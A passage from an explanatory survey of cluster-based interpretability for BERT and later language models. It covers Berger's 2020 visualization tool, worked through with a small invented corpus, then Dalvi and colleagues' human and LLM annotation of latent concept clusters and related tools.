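| Relationships | Coreference between two words | 72.96 | 76.88 |

BERT's gains over fixed vectors are largest for chunks and named entities, so a display of phrases can reveal a lot. It is unlikely to reveal much about coreference, because BERT's vectors beat fixed ones by only about four points on a test where guessing would get roughly half the answers right.

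But a high probe score doesn't guarantee a matching cluster. A probe can learn which directions in the 768-dimensional space matter for its property and ignore the rest, whereas k-means gives all 768 numbers equal weight. If part of speech accounts for little of the variation among the vectors, a probe may recover it almost perfectly while k-means groups the words by topic or spelling.

### How exclusively words belong to a cluster

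Three invented sentences are enough to work through all three charts. The letter after each word is its cluster:

- The/D old/A stone/N chapel/N stands/V
- The/D stone/N is/V old/A
- A/D stone/A tower/N fell/V

The letters stand for determiner, adjective, noun and verb to make the example readable. The tool itself shows no such names.

The membership view deals with the task about context. For a word *w* and a cluster *l*, let $c(w,l)$ be the number of times the word occurs in that cluster. Its membership is the share of all its occurrences that fall there:

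$$p(w,l) = \frac{c(w,l)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} c(w,j)}.$$

"Stone" occurs three times, twice in N and once in A, so its membership is 2/3 in N, 1/3 in A and zero in D and V. "Old" occurs twice, both times in A, so its membership in A is 1. Every other word also has a membership of 1 in a single cluster.

Each cluster gets a small chart with membership along the horizontal axis. The height of the shaded area shows how many words have roughly that membership. For N, the values are 2/3 ("stone"), 1 ("chapel") and 1 ("tower"). For A, they are 1/3 ("stone") and 1 ("old"). The tool leaves out zeros because they would dominate the chart. Even in this example, the nine distinct words and four clusters make 36 combinations, 26 of which are zero. The tool then smooths the remaining values by kernel density estimation, which replaces each value with a small bump and adds up the bumps.

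Berger reads a chart concentrated at 1 as a sign that the cluster's words have one meaning regardless of context, and a more even spread as a sign that their meaning depends on context. Suppose one cluster contains past-tense forms used as adjectives and another contains past-tense forms used as verbs. A word such as "ruined" could occur in both ("the ruined abbey", "fire ruined the abbey") and would have an intermediate membership in each. The charts alone wouldn't show that the clusters share the word. In the invented corpus, "stone" adds a bump at 2/3 to N's chart and another at 1/3 to A's, but the user can't tell that both bumps come from the same word until they brush one of the charts.

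A peak at 1 is weaker evidence than this reading suggests, because a word that occurs once always scores 1. Its single occurrence lies in some cluster, so the numerator and denominator are both 1. Six of the nine words in the example ("chapel", "stands", "is", "a", "tower" and "fell") score 1 for this reason. In a typical book, roughly half the distinct words occur only once, and the chart gives each of them the same weight as a word that occurs a thousand times.

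The problem is milder for words that occur a few times. Suppose a word would fall in a cluster 90% of the time in a very long text. If it occurs three times in the book and the occurrences are independent, it will score exactly 1 with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Dropping words with fewer than, say, ten occurrences would remove most of this effect, though it would also remove most of the vocabulary.

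But smoothing can make the peak at 1 look too low, because half of a symmetric bump centred on 1 extends past the end of the axis, where no membership can lie. Unless the software corrects for this, the chart shows the peak at about half its proper height. The paper mentions no correction and doesn't give the width of the bumps.

Membership is also only loosely connected to meaning. If k-means had merged A and N into one cluster, "stone" would have a membership of 1, even though the sentences would still use the word in the same way. A cluster that collects nouns of every kind would give "bank" a membership of 1 even if half the word's occurrences were about rivers. Membership therefore depends on how finely the algorithm divides the data, and a different *k* would change how much context appears to matter.

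A word's vectors are most alike in the lowest layers, so high membership is expected there and is weak evidence of whether the word has one sense or several.

### How long the runs of a cluster are

The next view deals with phrases. Within each sentence, the tool joins neighbouring words that belong to the same cluster, and Berger calls the resulting run a phrase. The first sentence becomes four phrases:

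[The] [old] [stone chapel] [stands]

The second and third sentences also have four phrases each, all of them single words. The tool then counts, for each cluster, how many phrases have one word, two words and so on:

| Cluster | Length 1 | Length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| N | 2 | 1 |
| V | 3 | 0 |

The view shows this table as a heatmap, with a row of squares for each cluster and darker squares for higher counts. A user can read down a column to compare clusters at one phrase length, or along a row to see how phrase length varies within one cluster. A cluster with many long phrases might contain multi-word names or a recurring part of a sentence. The most interesting squares are often the faintest, because long phrases are rarer than short ones in almost any cluster.

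These phrases differ from grammatical ones. "The old stone chapel" is a single noun phrase, but the tool splits it into three because its words lie in three clusters. The tool can also join words from separate noun phrases, such as "monks" and "bread" in "They gave monks bread", which form one run of length 2 if both belong to N.

Chunking datasets commonly avoid the second problem with an extra label. In the BIO scheme, which Liu and colleagues describe for probes of this kind, one tag marks the beginning of a chunk, another marks words inside it, and a third marks words outside any chunk. "Monks" and "bread" would each get a beginning tag. K-means can't mark beginnings unless the model happens to place the first words of phrases in a cluster of their own.

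The heatmap also has no baseline for chance. Suppose a cluster contains a share *q* of all words and the labels fall at random, ignoring where sentences end. After each word in a run, the next word belongs to the same cluster with probability *q*, so the chance that a run has length *L* is

$$P(L) = (1-q)\,q^{L-1}.$$

An average cluster among 50 has *q* = 0.02, so about 2% of its runs would be longer than one word by chance. If a fifth of them are longer, the pattern is clearly systematic. For a cluster that covers a tenth of the text, the chance figure is 10%. The heatmap shows raw counts, which rise with cluster size, so a dark square at length 2 could reflect a real tendency to form phrases or just a large cluster.

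### Which clusters appear together

The third view counts pairs of phrases within a sentence and is meant to reveal relationships between clusters. For each pair, it records which cluster comes first, which comes second and how far apart they are. Berger describes the count in words. Written out, if $g_i$ is the cluster of the *i*-th phrase in a sentence, the count for clusters *a* and *b* at spacing *s* is

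$$C(a,b,s) = \sum_{\text{sentences}} \#\{\,i : g_i = a,\ g_{i+s} = b\,\}.$$

A spacing of 1 means that the two phrases are next to each other, and a spacing of 2 means that one phrase stands between them. The first sentence has the phrase sequence D, A, N, V. It contributes three pairs at spacing 1 (D–A, A–N and N–V), two at spacing 2 (D–N and A–V) and one at spacing 3 (D–V). The third sentence has the same sequence and contributes the same pairs. The second sentence runs D, N, V, A. In the table of totals below, each cell lists the counts at spacings 1, 2 and 3, with a dash where all are zero:

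| Left phrase | D on right | A on right | N on right | V on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| A | – | – | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| N | – | 0, 1, 0 | – | 3, 0, 0 |
| V | – | 1, 0, 0 | – | – |

The tool draws a grid with the same layout and a tiny area chart in each cell. Rows give the left-hand cluster and columns the right-hand one. Each chart shows spacing on the horizontal axis and count on the vertical axis. The cell for A followed by N has a spike of 2 at its left edge and nothing after it, because both of its pairs are direct neighbours ("old" before "stone chapel", and "stone" before "tower"). The cell for N followed by A has a single count at spacing 2, from "stone is old". A user who noticed the A-then-N cell and read the sentences behind it could work out that A contains words that describe those in N.

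All four diagonal cells, which pair a cluster with itself, are empty here because no sentence has two phrases from the same cluster. In "tower near chapel", N would be paired with itself at spacing 2, provided "near" belongs to another cluster. But a diagonal count is always zero at spacing 1, because the tool joins neighbouring words from the same cluster into one phrase. Berger points out these zeros in the paper's main illustration.

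The view designed for relationships therefore never shows those between adjacent words of the same cluster. A researcher studying dependencies would want to find "stone chapel", a compound in which one noun modifies another. But it appears only in the heatmap, as a dark square at length 2 that looks just like the one for "monks bread".

Spacing counts phrases, not words, so a pattern can still hold when a description gets longer. "The old chapel" and "The old grey ruined chapel" both put D and N at spacing 2, as long as all the adjectives belong to A. If the adjectives fall into two clusters, the spacing can change even though the grammar is the same.

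Most area charts will slope down to the right whatever the language is like, because a sentence with *m* phrases has *m* − 1 pairs at spacing 1, *m* − 2 at spacing 2 and so on. In the invented corpus, the totals over all cells are 9, 6 and 3 for spacings 1, 2 and 3. Only a departure from the downward slope, such as a spike at spacing 3, suggests a pattern. Long sentences also contribute far more pairs than short ones. A sentence of 20 phrases has 190 pairs, about as many as 32 sentences of four phrases.

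Pairs of common clusters can have high counts just because the clusters are common. A standard remedy is to compare each count with the number expected if left-hand and right-hand clusters were paired at random. Of the nine adjacent pairs in the example, A is on the left in two and N is on the right in three, so the expected count for A followed by N is 2 × 3 / 9, or about 0.67. The actual count is 2, three times the expected count. N followed by V has an actual count of 3 and an expected count of 1, which is the same ratio. In the grid, the second spike is 1.5 times as tall as the first, though the two associations are equally strong relative to this baseline.

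A pattern in the grid doesn't identify a dependency. In the first sentence, "old" modifies "chapel", and in the second it describes "stone". A dependency probe takes the vectors of two words and predicts whether they are linked. The grid records these two links in different cells (A followed by N, and N followed by A), mixed in with pairs that have no direct link, such as "The" and "stands". It can show that adjectives often come just before nouns, but not which noun a given adjective belongs to.

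Berger suggests that cells on the diagonal might reflect coreference. This seems unlikely to work well, even apart from the weak probe scores. A pronoun and the name it refers to will often lie in different clusters, so the tool will count the pair off the diagonal. When they are in different sentences, as they often are in a book, the tool doesn't count them.

### What one changed label does to the charts

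The invented corpus also shows why figures on stability would have been useful. Suppose a second run of k-means puts "stone" in "A stone tower fell" into N and leaves everything else alone. One of the 13 labels has changed, so the distance between the two clusterings is 1/13, or about 8%. All three charts change with it:

| Quantity | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of "stone" in N | 2/3 | 1 |
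| Phrases of length 2 in N | 1 | 2 |
| A directly before N | 2 | 1 |

In the second run, "stone" no longer seems to depend on context, N appears more likely to form phrases, and the link from A to N is half as strong. Changing a single label makes no visible difference in a book of 100,000 words, but k-means uses the same centres for all borderline cases, so a small shift in them can relabel a whole group of similar words at once. Nouns that modify other nouns are a plausible group of this kind, and a book about stone chapels would contain thousands of them. Even a clustering that reproduces 92% of its labels could therefore show a user a different relationship between adjectives and nouns.

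### Fifty glyphs and 2,500 cells

The tool gives each cluster its own glyph, a small abstract symbol, to connect the charts. Glyphs run along the top of the grid and down its side, where they line up with the rows of the heatmap and the membership charts. They also mark the phrases in the example sentences.

Berger chose glyphs over colours because there can be many clusters and people have trouble telling many colours apart, especially in a complicated layout. Berger cites Haroz and Whitney (2012), *How Capacity Limits of Attention Influence Information Visualization Effectiveness*. They asked people to find a target, spot the odd one out and judge how many categories were present, varying the layout and the number of different elements. Their experiments compared colour with motion, so they support the worry about colour but don't show that glyphs do better.

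Later research confirms that 50 colours would be too many. For an experiment on charts, *Redundant is Not Redundant* (2026) started with 200 candidate colours and kept the largest set in which every pair was noticeably different, which contained only 37. *Revisiting Categorical Color Perception in Scatterplots* (2024) found that adding categories significantly reduces accuracy, and it discusses no more than ten categories.

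It's less clear that shapes solve the problem. *Characterizing Visualization Perception with Psychological Phenomena* (2025) cites earlier evidence that shapes may work less well than colours for complex categorical data, and that people can recognize and distinguish only a limited number of shapes. *Shape It Up* (2024) says designers have mostly chosen sets of shapes by rule of thumb. People with colour vision deficiencies can use shapes, however. All of this later evidence comes from scatterplots, where people compare groups of points. In Berger's tool, a user instead has to match a glyph above a phrase with one in a strip of up to 50, and Berger's paper doesn't test how accurately people do this.

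Glyphs also don't show what is in a cluster. RNNVis's word clouds display words such as "would, could, should" directly, while users of Berger's tool have to remember what a square or other symbol turned out to stand for.

A more basic problem is the grid's size. With 50 clusters, it has 50 × 50 = 2,500 cells, each with its own area chart. If the grid is 1,000 pixels wide, each cell is 20 pixels wide, so a chart showing ten spacings has two pixels for each. Doubling the number of clusters, *k*, to make them finer would quadruple the number of cells to 10,000.

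The tool therefore lets the user show fewer clusters, starting with those that have the most distinct words. With ten clusters, the grid shrinks to 100 cells. Ranking by distinct words favours large classes such as nouns and verbs. It tends to hide clusters of a few very common words, such as articles and prepositions, although these words mark much of a sentence's grammatical structure. In the invented corpus, N and V have three distinct words each, while A and D have two. A user who asked for two clusters would get N and V, and the grid would no longer show the pattern of A before N.

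## Berger's 2020 tool in use: linked selections, example sentences and what three users found

Even with the grid cut to ten clusters, a newcomer faces 100 small charts and has little idea where to look. Berger's tool lets the user narrow the search by brushing a range of memberships or phrase lengths. Each chart then shows the counts for the selected words or phrases in purple, on top of the full counts. Clicking on a chart shows the sentences it is based on.

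### How a selection travels between the charts

When a user brushes a range on a cluster's membership chart, the tool selects every word whose membership in that cluster falls within the range and highlights its occurrences in all clusters. Purple areas in the other membership charts show where else the selected words occur. Brushing the heatmap selects phrases of certain lengths, but only in the cluster whose row the user brushed. In the grid, both brushes restrict only the left-hand phrase of each pair.

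The three invented sentences show how the two brushes differ. "Stone" has a membership of 2/3 in the noun cluster N and 1/3 in the adjective cluster A, so brushing N's chart around 2/3 selects that word alone. Brushing length 2 in N's row of the heatmap instead selects one phrase, "stone chapel". If a phrase counts as selected whenever it contains a selected word, the two brushes highlight these pairs:

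| Left, then right | Spacing | All pairs | Membership brush ("stone") | Length brush ("stone chapel") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, then V | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| N, then A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, then N | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, then V | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The membership brush was on N's chart, but it also highlights pairs that start with A, because one of the three uses of "stone" is among them. This can show a user that a word has more than one kind of use. If the brush had filtered only N, as the length brush does, the user would not have seen the use in "stone tower".

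Restricting only the left-hand phrase keeps the display simple, but a brush then shows only what follows the selected words. For English nouns, the preceding words are more helpful, since articles and adjectives usually come first. A user who has brushed "stone chapel" sees that a verb follows, but the purple areas don't show "the" or "old". The user can still click on a cell with N on the right, but the resulting list will cover all of N's phrases, whatever their length.

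### From a count to a sentence

To drill down, the user clicks on a cell of the grid at a particular spacing. The tool marks the spot with a green arrow, highlights the glyphs of the two clusters, and lists sentences that contain the pair at that spacing. If a brush is active, the list includes only pairs that satisfy it. In the invented corpus, clicking on A followed by N at spacing 1 would bring up the first and third sentences. With "stone" brushed, only the third would remain:

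[A] [stone] [tower] [fell]

The brackets mark the phrases, and each phrase is labeled with its cluster's glyph. A long sentence has many glyphs, so the user can hide all except those for the two selected clusters.

The sentences contain information that the counts leave out. The cell for A followed by N has a count of 2, but one pair describes a building's age ("old") and the other its material ("stone"), and only "stone" can also be a noun. A reader can also see whether the two phrases in a pair are related, which matters more at wider spacings, where they may be in different clauses.

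A popular cell in a real book could match hundreds of sentences, and Berger doesn't say how the tool orders them or whether it shows them all. If people read only the first screenful, their idea of a cluster depends on that order. Showing a random sample would be safest.

### Nouns, and nouns that act like adjectives

The published use case applies these steps to layer 9 of BERT's 12 layers. The text is Butler's *Scottish Cathedrals and Abbeys*, a 1901 guide to medieval churches. It covers the cathedrals one by one, then a selection of collegiate churches, parish churches and monasteries, and ends with a list of architectural terms.

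The user starts with the membership chart of a cluster whose glyph is a square and brushes the high end, which selects words that nearly always fall in that cluster. Berger calls these words context-independent. Purple areas then appear in the grid. When the user clicks a cell, the example sentences show that the selected words are nouns.

The user then returns to the same chart and brushes a lower range to select words that fall in the square cluster only some of the time. Purple areas now appear in other clusters' charts too, and the grid shows a spike for two different clusters directly next to each other. The sentences behind this spike contain adjective-noun pairs in which the words acting as adjectives can also be nouns. One such word is "master", from a similar selection that Berger illustrates for the last layer.

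"Cathedral", in the book's introduction by Robert Herbert Story, is an example of the kind of word involved. It modifies a noun in "the whole cathedral system" and is the subject of the sentence in "The cathedral would have stood out". The use case suggests that BERT's vectors for such uses differ enough for k-means to put some such words in two clusters without any grammatical labels.

Part of the finding follows from the selection itself. Once the user has established that the square cluster holds nouns, brushing its middle range picks out words that are sometimes nouns, so the adjectives in the resulting sentences can naturally also be nouns. The user discovered that the other uses of these words gather in one cluster and that this cluster's words often stand directly before a noun, neither of which followed from the selection.

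It's less certain that the second cluster is one of adjectives. Many grammarians would call "cathedral" in "cathedral system" a noun that modifies another noun, and annotated corpora often tag it that way, so the cluster might correspond to a position just before a noun rather than to a part of speech. One test is a sentence like "The stone is old", where the adjective stands alone after a verb. If "old" falls in the same cluster there as in "the old chapel", the cluster looks like one of adjectives; otherwise, position is the better explanation. A user could investigate this in the tool by clicking on cells that pair a verb cluster with the supposed adjective cluster, but the use case doesn't include this step.

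The label "context-independent" may also not fit every word the first brush selects. The selection includes every word in the square cluster that appears only once in the book, since such words always score 1. The sentences can show that these words are nouns, but not that their meaning stays the same across contexts.

### Time expressions in *Moby Dick*

A second example uses the length brush on *Moby Dick*. The user brushes phrases of more than one word in one cluster's row, then clicks a cell of the grid. The bracketed phrases in the sentences that appear are multi-word expressions of time.

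The heatmap alone doesn't show what the phrases are, only how long they are. Without the brush, the example sentences might not have helped much either, because single words could have filled the list.

The expression "some years ago", which opens the novel's second sentence, combines a determiner, a noun and an adverb. If k-means puts all three words in one cluster, their vectors are more alike than their word classes would suggest, most likely because BERT represents them as parts of one expression. The LSTMVis plot of noun and verb phrases couldn't provide this sort of evidence. Berger doesn't take the example that far. Doing so would require counting how many of the novel's time expressions fall entirely within this cluster, and how many of the cluster's long phrases are about something else.

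### What three students found

Berger also gave the tool to three graduate students in computer science, all with some experience with visual interfaces. They explored it without set tasks and answered two questions about what insights they had found and whether the interface was easy to use.

One participant quickly identified adjectives and nouns. Another found dates and groups of words related by meaning, including one about religion ("church", "chapel") and one about buildings ("monument", "exterior"). The third compared layers and noticed that in later layers, words belong less exclusively to one cluster and phrase lengths vary more.

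The groups for parts of speech and dates are credible, but probes already test for those properties. The groups of religious and architectural words are closer to the unexpected properties that clustering was meant to find, because standard probes for names or parts of speech have no category for church-related words.

The choice of book probably helped here. K-means puts its centres where the vectors are, and a guide to cathedrals supplies thousands of words about worship and masonry. A collection of recipes might well have produced clusters for ingredients and utensils, with "church" and "chapel" in some general group of places. The clusters show distinctions that BERT can make, but the text determines which of those distinctions get their own clusters. Loading a second book on an unrelated subject would have shown which clusters persist.

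Something similar may be true of the dates. Church history is full of them, and the Project Gutenberg file opens with pages of publisher's advertisements that quote reviews with dates such as "17th August 1896". Berger doesn't mention removing these pages. Dates are also easy to cluster. Sevastjanova and El-Assady report in *WEC-Explainer*, a framework for studying how context changes embeddings, that BERT's vectors for year numbers remain similar to each other in every layer, whatever the surrounding sentence. A cluster of dates may therefore reflect the form of the numbers more than their role in the text.

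The third participant's observation about layers has the best independent support. Ethayarajh had already compared words' vectors across sentences and found that each word's vectors spread out in later layers. This spread makes k-means more likely to divide them among several clusters, which is what the student saw. *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?* (2023) confirmed the trend for BERT and found that, within the layers, the output of the attention step shows it earlier and more strongly than the steps that follow.

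The growing variety of phrase lengths is harder to explain. Sevastjanova and El-Assady found that the vectors of words in the same sentence become more alike in BERT's upper layers. If this holds for neighbouring words in Butler's book, more of them would share a cluster and the phrases would get longer. But this is a guess, because the student remarked on the variety of lengths rather than an increase in length, and Berger gives no counts for any layer.

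Users also have to remember one layer's chart to compare it with another's, because the tool displays one layer at a time. Each layer has its own vectors and is clustered separately, so the square cluster in layer 9 has no particular counterpart in layer 3. A user can compare the general shape of the charts, as this student did, but can't follow a single cluster up through the layers.

On the second question, the participants found the design rather complex. One needed some time to understand it but could then move between the views. Another found the complexity overwhelming at times, which made it harder to discover things. These were computer scientists who had used visual interfaces before, so a linguist without that experience would probably struggle at least as much. The brushing rules may add to the difficulty. Users have to remember that one brush reaches every cluster, the other reaches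 only one, and both ignore the right-hand phrase. They also have to remember what each abstract glyph stands for.

Berger calls the feedback preliminary and encouraging. It shows that people can find recognisable groups of words with the tool, but not how often they misread one, because nobody checked the students' interpretations against labelled text, and people asked what insights they found have little reason to list the patterns that yielded none.

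### The planned extensions and Berger's later tools

At the end of the 2020 paper, Berger planned to seek feedback from linguists and experts in language processing, and to extend the tool so that users could compare embeddings, particularly across layers. No follow-up study of the BERT tool seems to have appeared, and Berger's later work on related problems deals with images. Other researchers have worked on comparing layers. For instance, *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) links maps of successive layers, and its evaluation included interviews with experts.

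*CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), which Berger co-wrote, presents a tool for comparing layers of image-recognition networks, or whole networks. It avoids the problem of unmatched clusters by describing each neuron (a single unit of the network) with words from a shared list of concepts. A second model, trained on images and text, matches the neurons to the concepts. A user can then see which concepts appear or disappear between two layers. In one network, the neurons of an early layer mostly matched colours, while specific objects such as musical instruments appeared only in later layers.

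The tool can describe a neuron only with concepts from the shared vocabulary, which brings back some of the limits of probing. Thousands of concepts are less restrictive than 45 part-of-speech tags, but the matches can be odd. Li and colleagues found neurons for dogs that the second model had associated with "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey", presumably because people caption photographs with their pets' names. They also interviewed three people from their own institute, who called the interface intuitive but disagreed about the value of the concept hierarchy.

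*CUPID* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2024) again uses linked brushing and contextualized embeddings, but for objects in pictures. A user gives an image generator one description, such as a living room with a green couch, and the tool analyses the many resulting pictures. It computes a vector for each object in each picture, so the vector for a couch reflects how that couch looks. The tool maps how common different styles are and doesn't sort the objects into clusters.

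It also includes a correction for chance that the grid of cluster pairs lacked. To measure how strongly two things *a* and *b* are associated, Zhao and colleagues use pointwise mutual information, which in its general form is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

This measure is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence. In the living-room pictures, it helped show that the generator sometimes applies the requested green to the carpet, and that the couch then tends not to be green.

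The plan to consult linguists would have tested the BERT tool on people who work rather differently. According to Sevastjanova and El-Assady, experts in language processing want to compare layers and models to choose or improve one, while linguists typically bring a specific hypothesis and a dataset to test it on. Berger's tool accepts any list of sentences, so a linguist could load such a dataset. But the paper describes no way to search for a particular word or construction, and the tool has no grammatical labels for checking whether a cluster that seems to consist of adjectives really does.

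## What the clusters contain: labels from human annotators and from language models

Berger's three students named only a few clusters. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a random sample of BERT's clusters to find out how many of them people can make sense of. BERT is now an old model, but several later attempts to label clusters build on this study, including those in which a language model writes the labels.

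### A tree of a thousand clusters

Dalvi and colleagues used the same cased 12-layer BERT as Berger, but on 250,000 sentences of news from 2018. Of the roughly 5 million tokens in these sentences, they kept about 210,000. They dropped words that occurred once or more than ten times, and closed-class words such as articles and prepositions. They had to cut the data because the memory their clustering method uses grows with the square of the number of vectors, and 200,000 vectors need about 400 GB.

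The method, agglomerative hierarchical clustering, starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time. Under Ward's criterion, each step picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres, which is also the quantity k-means tries to keep low. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, a merger adds

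$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2.$$

Merging two single vectors that lie 2 units apart adds 2, while merging two clusters of 100 vectors each, with centres the same distance apart, adds 200. Large groups therefore stay separate unless they are very close.

Dalvi and colleagues stopped merging at 1,000 clusters per layer, or about 210 tokens per cluster. The merges form a tree, which k-means does not produce. Many clusters therefore have a sibling, which the algorithm would merge with them if it continued.

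### What the annotators decided

Labelling by hand is slow, so the annotators worked only on BERT's final layer. The researchers drew 279 of its 1,000 clusters at random and showed each cluster to three annotators as a word cloud, with the sentences the words came from.

An annotator first decided whether the cluster was meaningful, for example because its words shared a property of spelling, grammar or meaning. If so, the annotator picked an existing label or wrote a new one. Labels run from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several. If the cluster had a sibling, the annotator also decided whether the two would form a meaningful group, as American rock bands and British rock bands do.

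After the team settled disagreements, 243 clusters (87.1%) counted as meaningful and 36 did not. Of the 187 clusters with a sibling, 142 (75.9%) formed a meaningful group with it.

Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. On whether a cluster was meaningful, observed agreement was 92% but kappa was only 0.61. The annotators said yes so often that people answering at random in the same proportions would agree nearly 80% of the time. By convention, 0.61 counts as substantial agreement. But the paper's appendix shows that the researchers compared each annotator with the final consolidated answer, which that annotator had helped to decide. The agreement between independent annotators was probably lower.

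The study also had no control for how readily people see patterns. Many of the words left after filtering were names, and an annotator looking for any shared property might find one in a few names chosen at random. Including some shuffled clusters would have measured how often this happens, much as Hewitt and Liang's random tags provide a control for probes.

The annotators used 174 distinct labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical (about spelling or form) and 10 morphological (including parts of speech). The only syntactic label was for words at the start of a sentence. These counts do not establish that BERT's last layer sorts words almost entirely by meaning, because the set-up favoured semantic labels. Removing closed-class words took out much of the grammar, and the instructions told annotators to prioritise semantics, then syntax, then anything else. Meaning also allows finer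 subdivisions, and dozens of the semantic labels are for places of origin alone.

### Matching clusters with known categories

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with categories that linguists already use. Under their rule, a cluster $C$ matches a category $H$ if at least 90% of its tokens belong to the category:

$$\frac{|C \cap H|}{|C|} \ge 0.9.$$

A cluster can match a category while covering very little of it. A cluster of German place names, for instance, matches "proper noun" although most proper nouns lie elsewhere. The final layer gave these results:

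| Known categories | Matching clusters (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalization | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical categories (CCG) | 87 |
| Chunks | 63 |
| WordNet, a dictionary of related meanings | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |

A cluster can match several categories, so these figures can't be added to get the number of clusters that matched at least one, and the paper doesn't report that number.

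Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones raised the share of clusters that matched a tag from 30% to 50%. A cluster whose tokens are 60% singular nouns and 40% plural nouns fails the 90% rule when these are separate tags, but passes when both count as nouns. One BERT cluster, for example, mixed singular and plural nouns for food and plants.

Annotators found 87% of the clusters meaningful, while 30% matched a part of speech. This gap supports the case for clustering over probing, since people could name many groups that standard tag sets lack. Some of the gap may come from different standards, though. The annotators had no fixed threshold and could call a cluster meaningful even if a fifth of its words didn't fit.

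The clearest example of a distinction that tag sets miss is a pair of sibling clusters of decimal numbers, one containing percentages ("2.4 percent") and the other sums of money ("2.4 million dollars"). A part-of-speech tagger marks both as numbers. The digits can be identical, so the vectors must differ because of the surrounding words.

Another cluster grouped "Moms", "Mothers", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". Dalvi and colleagues read it as a cluster of female roles and as evidence that BERT associates domestic jobs with women. Their example is a headline that praises welfare staff for "good housekeeping" without indicating anyone's gender. This reading is plausible, but "maid" already refers to a woman, and all of these words relate to home and family. Checking where "uncle", "grandpa" and "butler" fall would help show whether the words are grouped by gender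 or by their connection to the household.

To compare layers, the researchers used known categories as a stand-in for human labels. Clusters of words with shared letter sequences were most common at BERT's input and became rarer in each later layer. Clusters that matched parts of speech and other grammatical categories were concentrated in the middle and upper layers. Clusters of sentence-initial words appeared only in the last layers, although BERT receives each word's position at the input.

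The team then extended the human labels to new text, producing a dataset called BERT ConceptNet. They trained a classifier to predict a token's cluster from its vector, because assigning each token to the cluster with the nearest centre worked poorly when clusters had irregular shapes. The classifier was 75% precise on held-out data, so they kept only predictions made with at least 97% confidence. This produced 997,195 labelled occurrences from 2 million further sentences, all based on human judgements of a few hundred clusters.

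### The ConceptX platform

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform used for these annotations. It shows each cluster as a word cloud in which more frequent words are larger, gives the source sentences, and lets the annotator look up unfamiliar words on Google without leaving the page. Otherwise, an annotator might dismiss a cluster of footballers' surnames, for example, as a random list. The platform can also suggest labels by matching clusters with known categories. This saves work, but a suggestion may steer the annotator away from a more specific label.

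Unlike Berger's tool, ConceptX doesn't show how clusters follow one another within a sentence. Its creators also used it on models trained to detect sentiment and hate speech, and found clusters of negative and toxic words in the final layers. They report no study of how well people use the platform. Members of the same team later released a web-based tool for discovering such clusters, described in *NxPlain* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2023).

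### Letting a language model write the labels

Labelling 279 clusters took three people, but a 12-layer model with 1,000 clusters per layer has 12,000 to label. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) therefore used ChatGPT to label clusters. Human judges found 90.7% of its labels acceptable, and rated them equal to or better than the human labels in 75.5% of cases. The team then produced a dataset of 39,000 labelled clusters.

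ChatGPT also tended to give clusters semantic labels even when their words shared something else, and it sometimes mislabelled clusters because it was given the words without their sentences. It also labelled clusters that the human annotators had found uninterpretable. Those labels may describe patterns the annotators missed, or ChatGPT may have made up patterns because the prompt called for them.

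Asking whether a label is acceptable is a lenient test, because a broad label such as "names" fits many clusters without identifying any of them. The labels that language models write for SAE features have the same weakness. A stricter test would be to give someone only the label and ask them to pick out the cluster's words from a mixed list.

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label clusters from models of program code. Without the surrounding code, GPT-4o labelled a cluster of "<" symbols "Opening Bracket", when the symbols marked constraints on data types. Adding worked examples and clarifications to the prompt made the labels more reliable. The researchers then had to merge 1,724 differently worded labels into 43 standard ones. On 500 clusters, they found that the language model's labels were often more consistent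 and expressive than those of their human annotators, who were computer science students.

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), Yu, Dalvi and colleagues tested whether text generated by a language model helps people understand a prediction. Their method finds the words that influenced the prediction most, looks up the clusters those words belong to, and asks ChatGPT to explain how the cluster relates to the input. Four annotators judged 50 examples. They found the clusters relevant and helpful, but mostly said that ChatGPT's text neither helped nor hindered them. When the model's prediction was wrong, ChatGPT often wrote that there was no relationship, which most annotators counted as a hindrance. A display that shows only a generated label may therefore leave out the more useful information, which is the cluster itself.

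### Clusters in Llama, Qwen and GPT-2

In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues applied clustering to more recent models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Their nine models included versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and the much older GPT-2 for comparison. Their method also lets a token belong to no cluster.

For each layer, they took the vectors of 100,000 tokens from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences and scaled each to length 1. The vectors had between 768 and 5,120 dimensions, which they then reduced to 50 with UMAP. UMAP is usually used to draw two-dimensional maps, but here it only prepares the vectors for clustering.

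The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds regions where points are crowded. It measures how far each point is from its 50th-nearest neighbour, a distance that is short in a crowded region. It then gradually raises the density that points need to stay connected, so one large group splits into smaller ones and the sparsest points drop out. A group must have at least 50 members to count as a cluster. Specht and colleagues keep the groups at the tips of the resulting tree of splits, which favours small, specific clusters, and treat all other points as noise.

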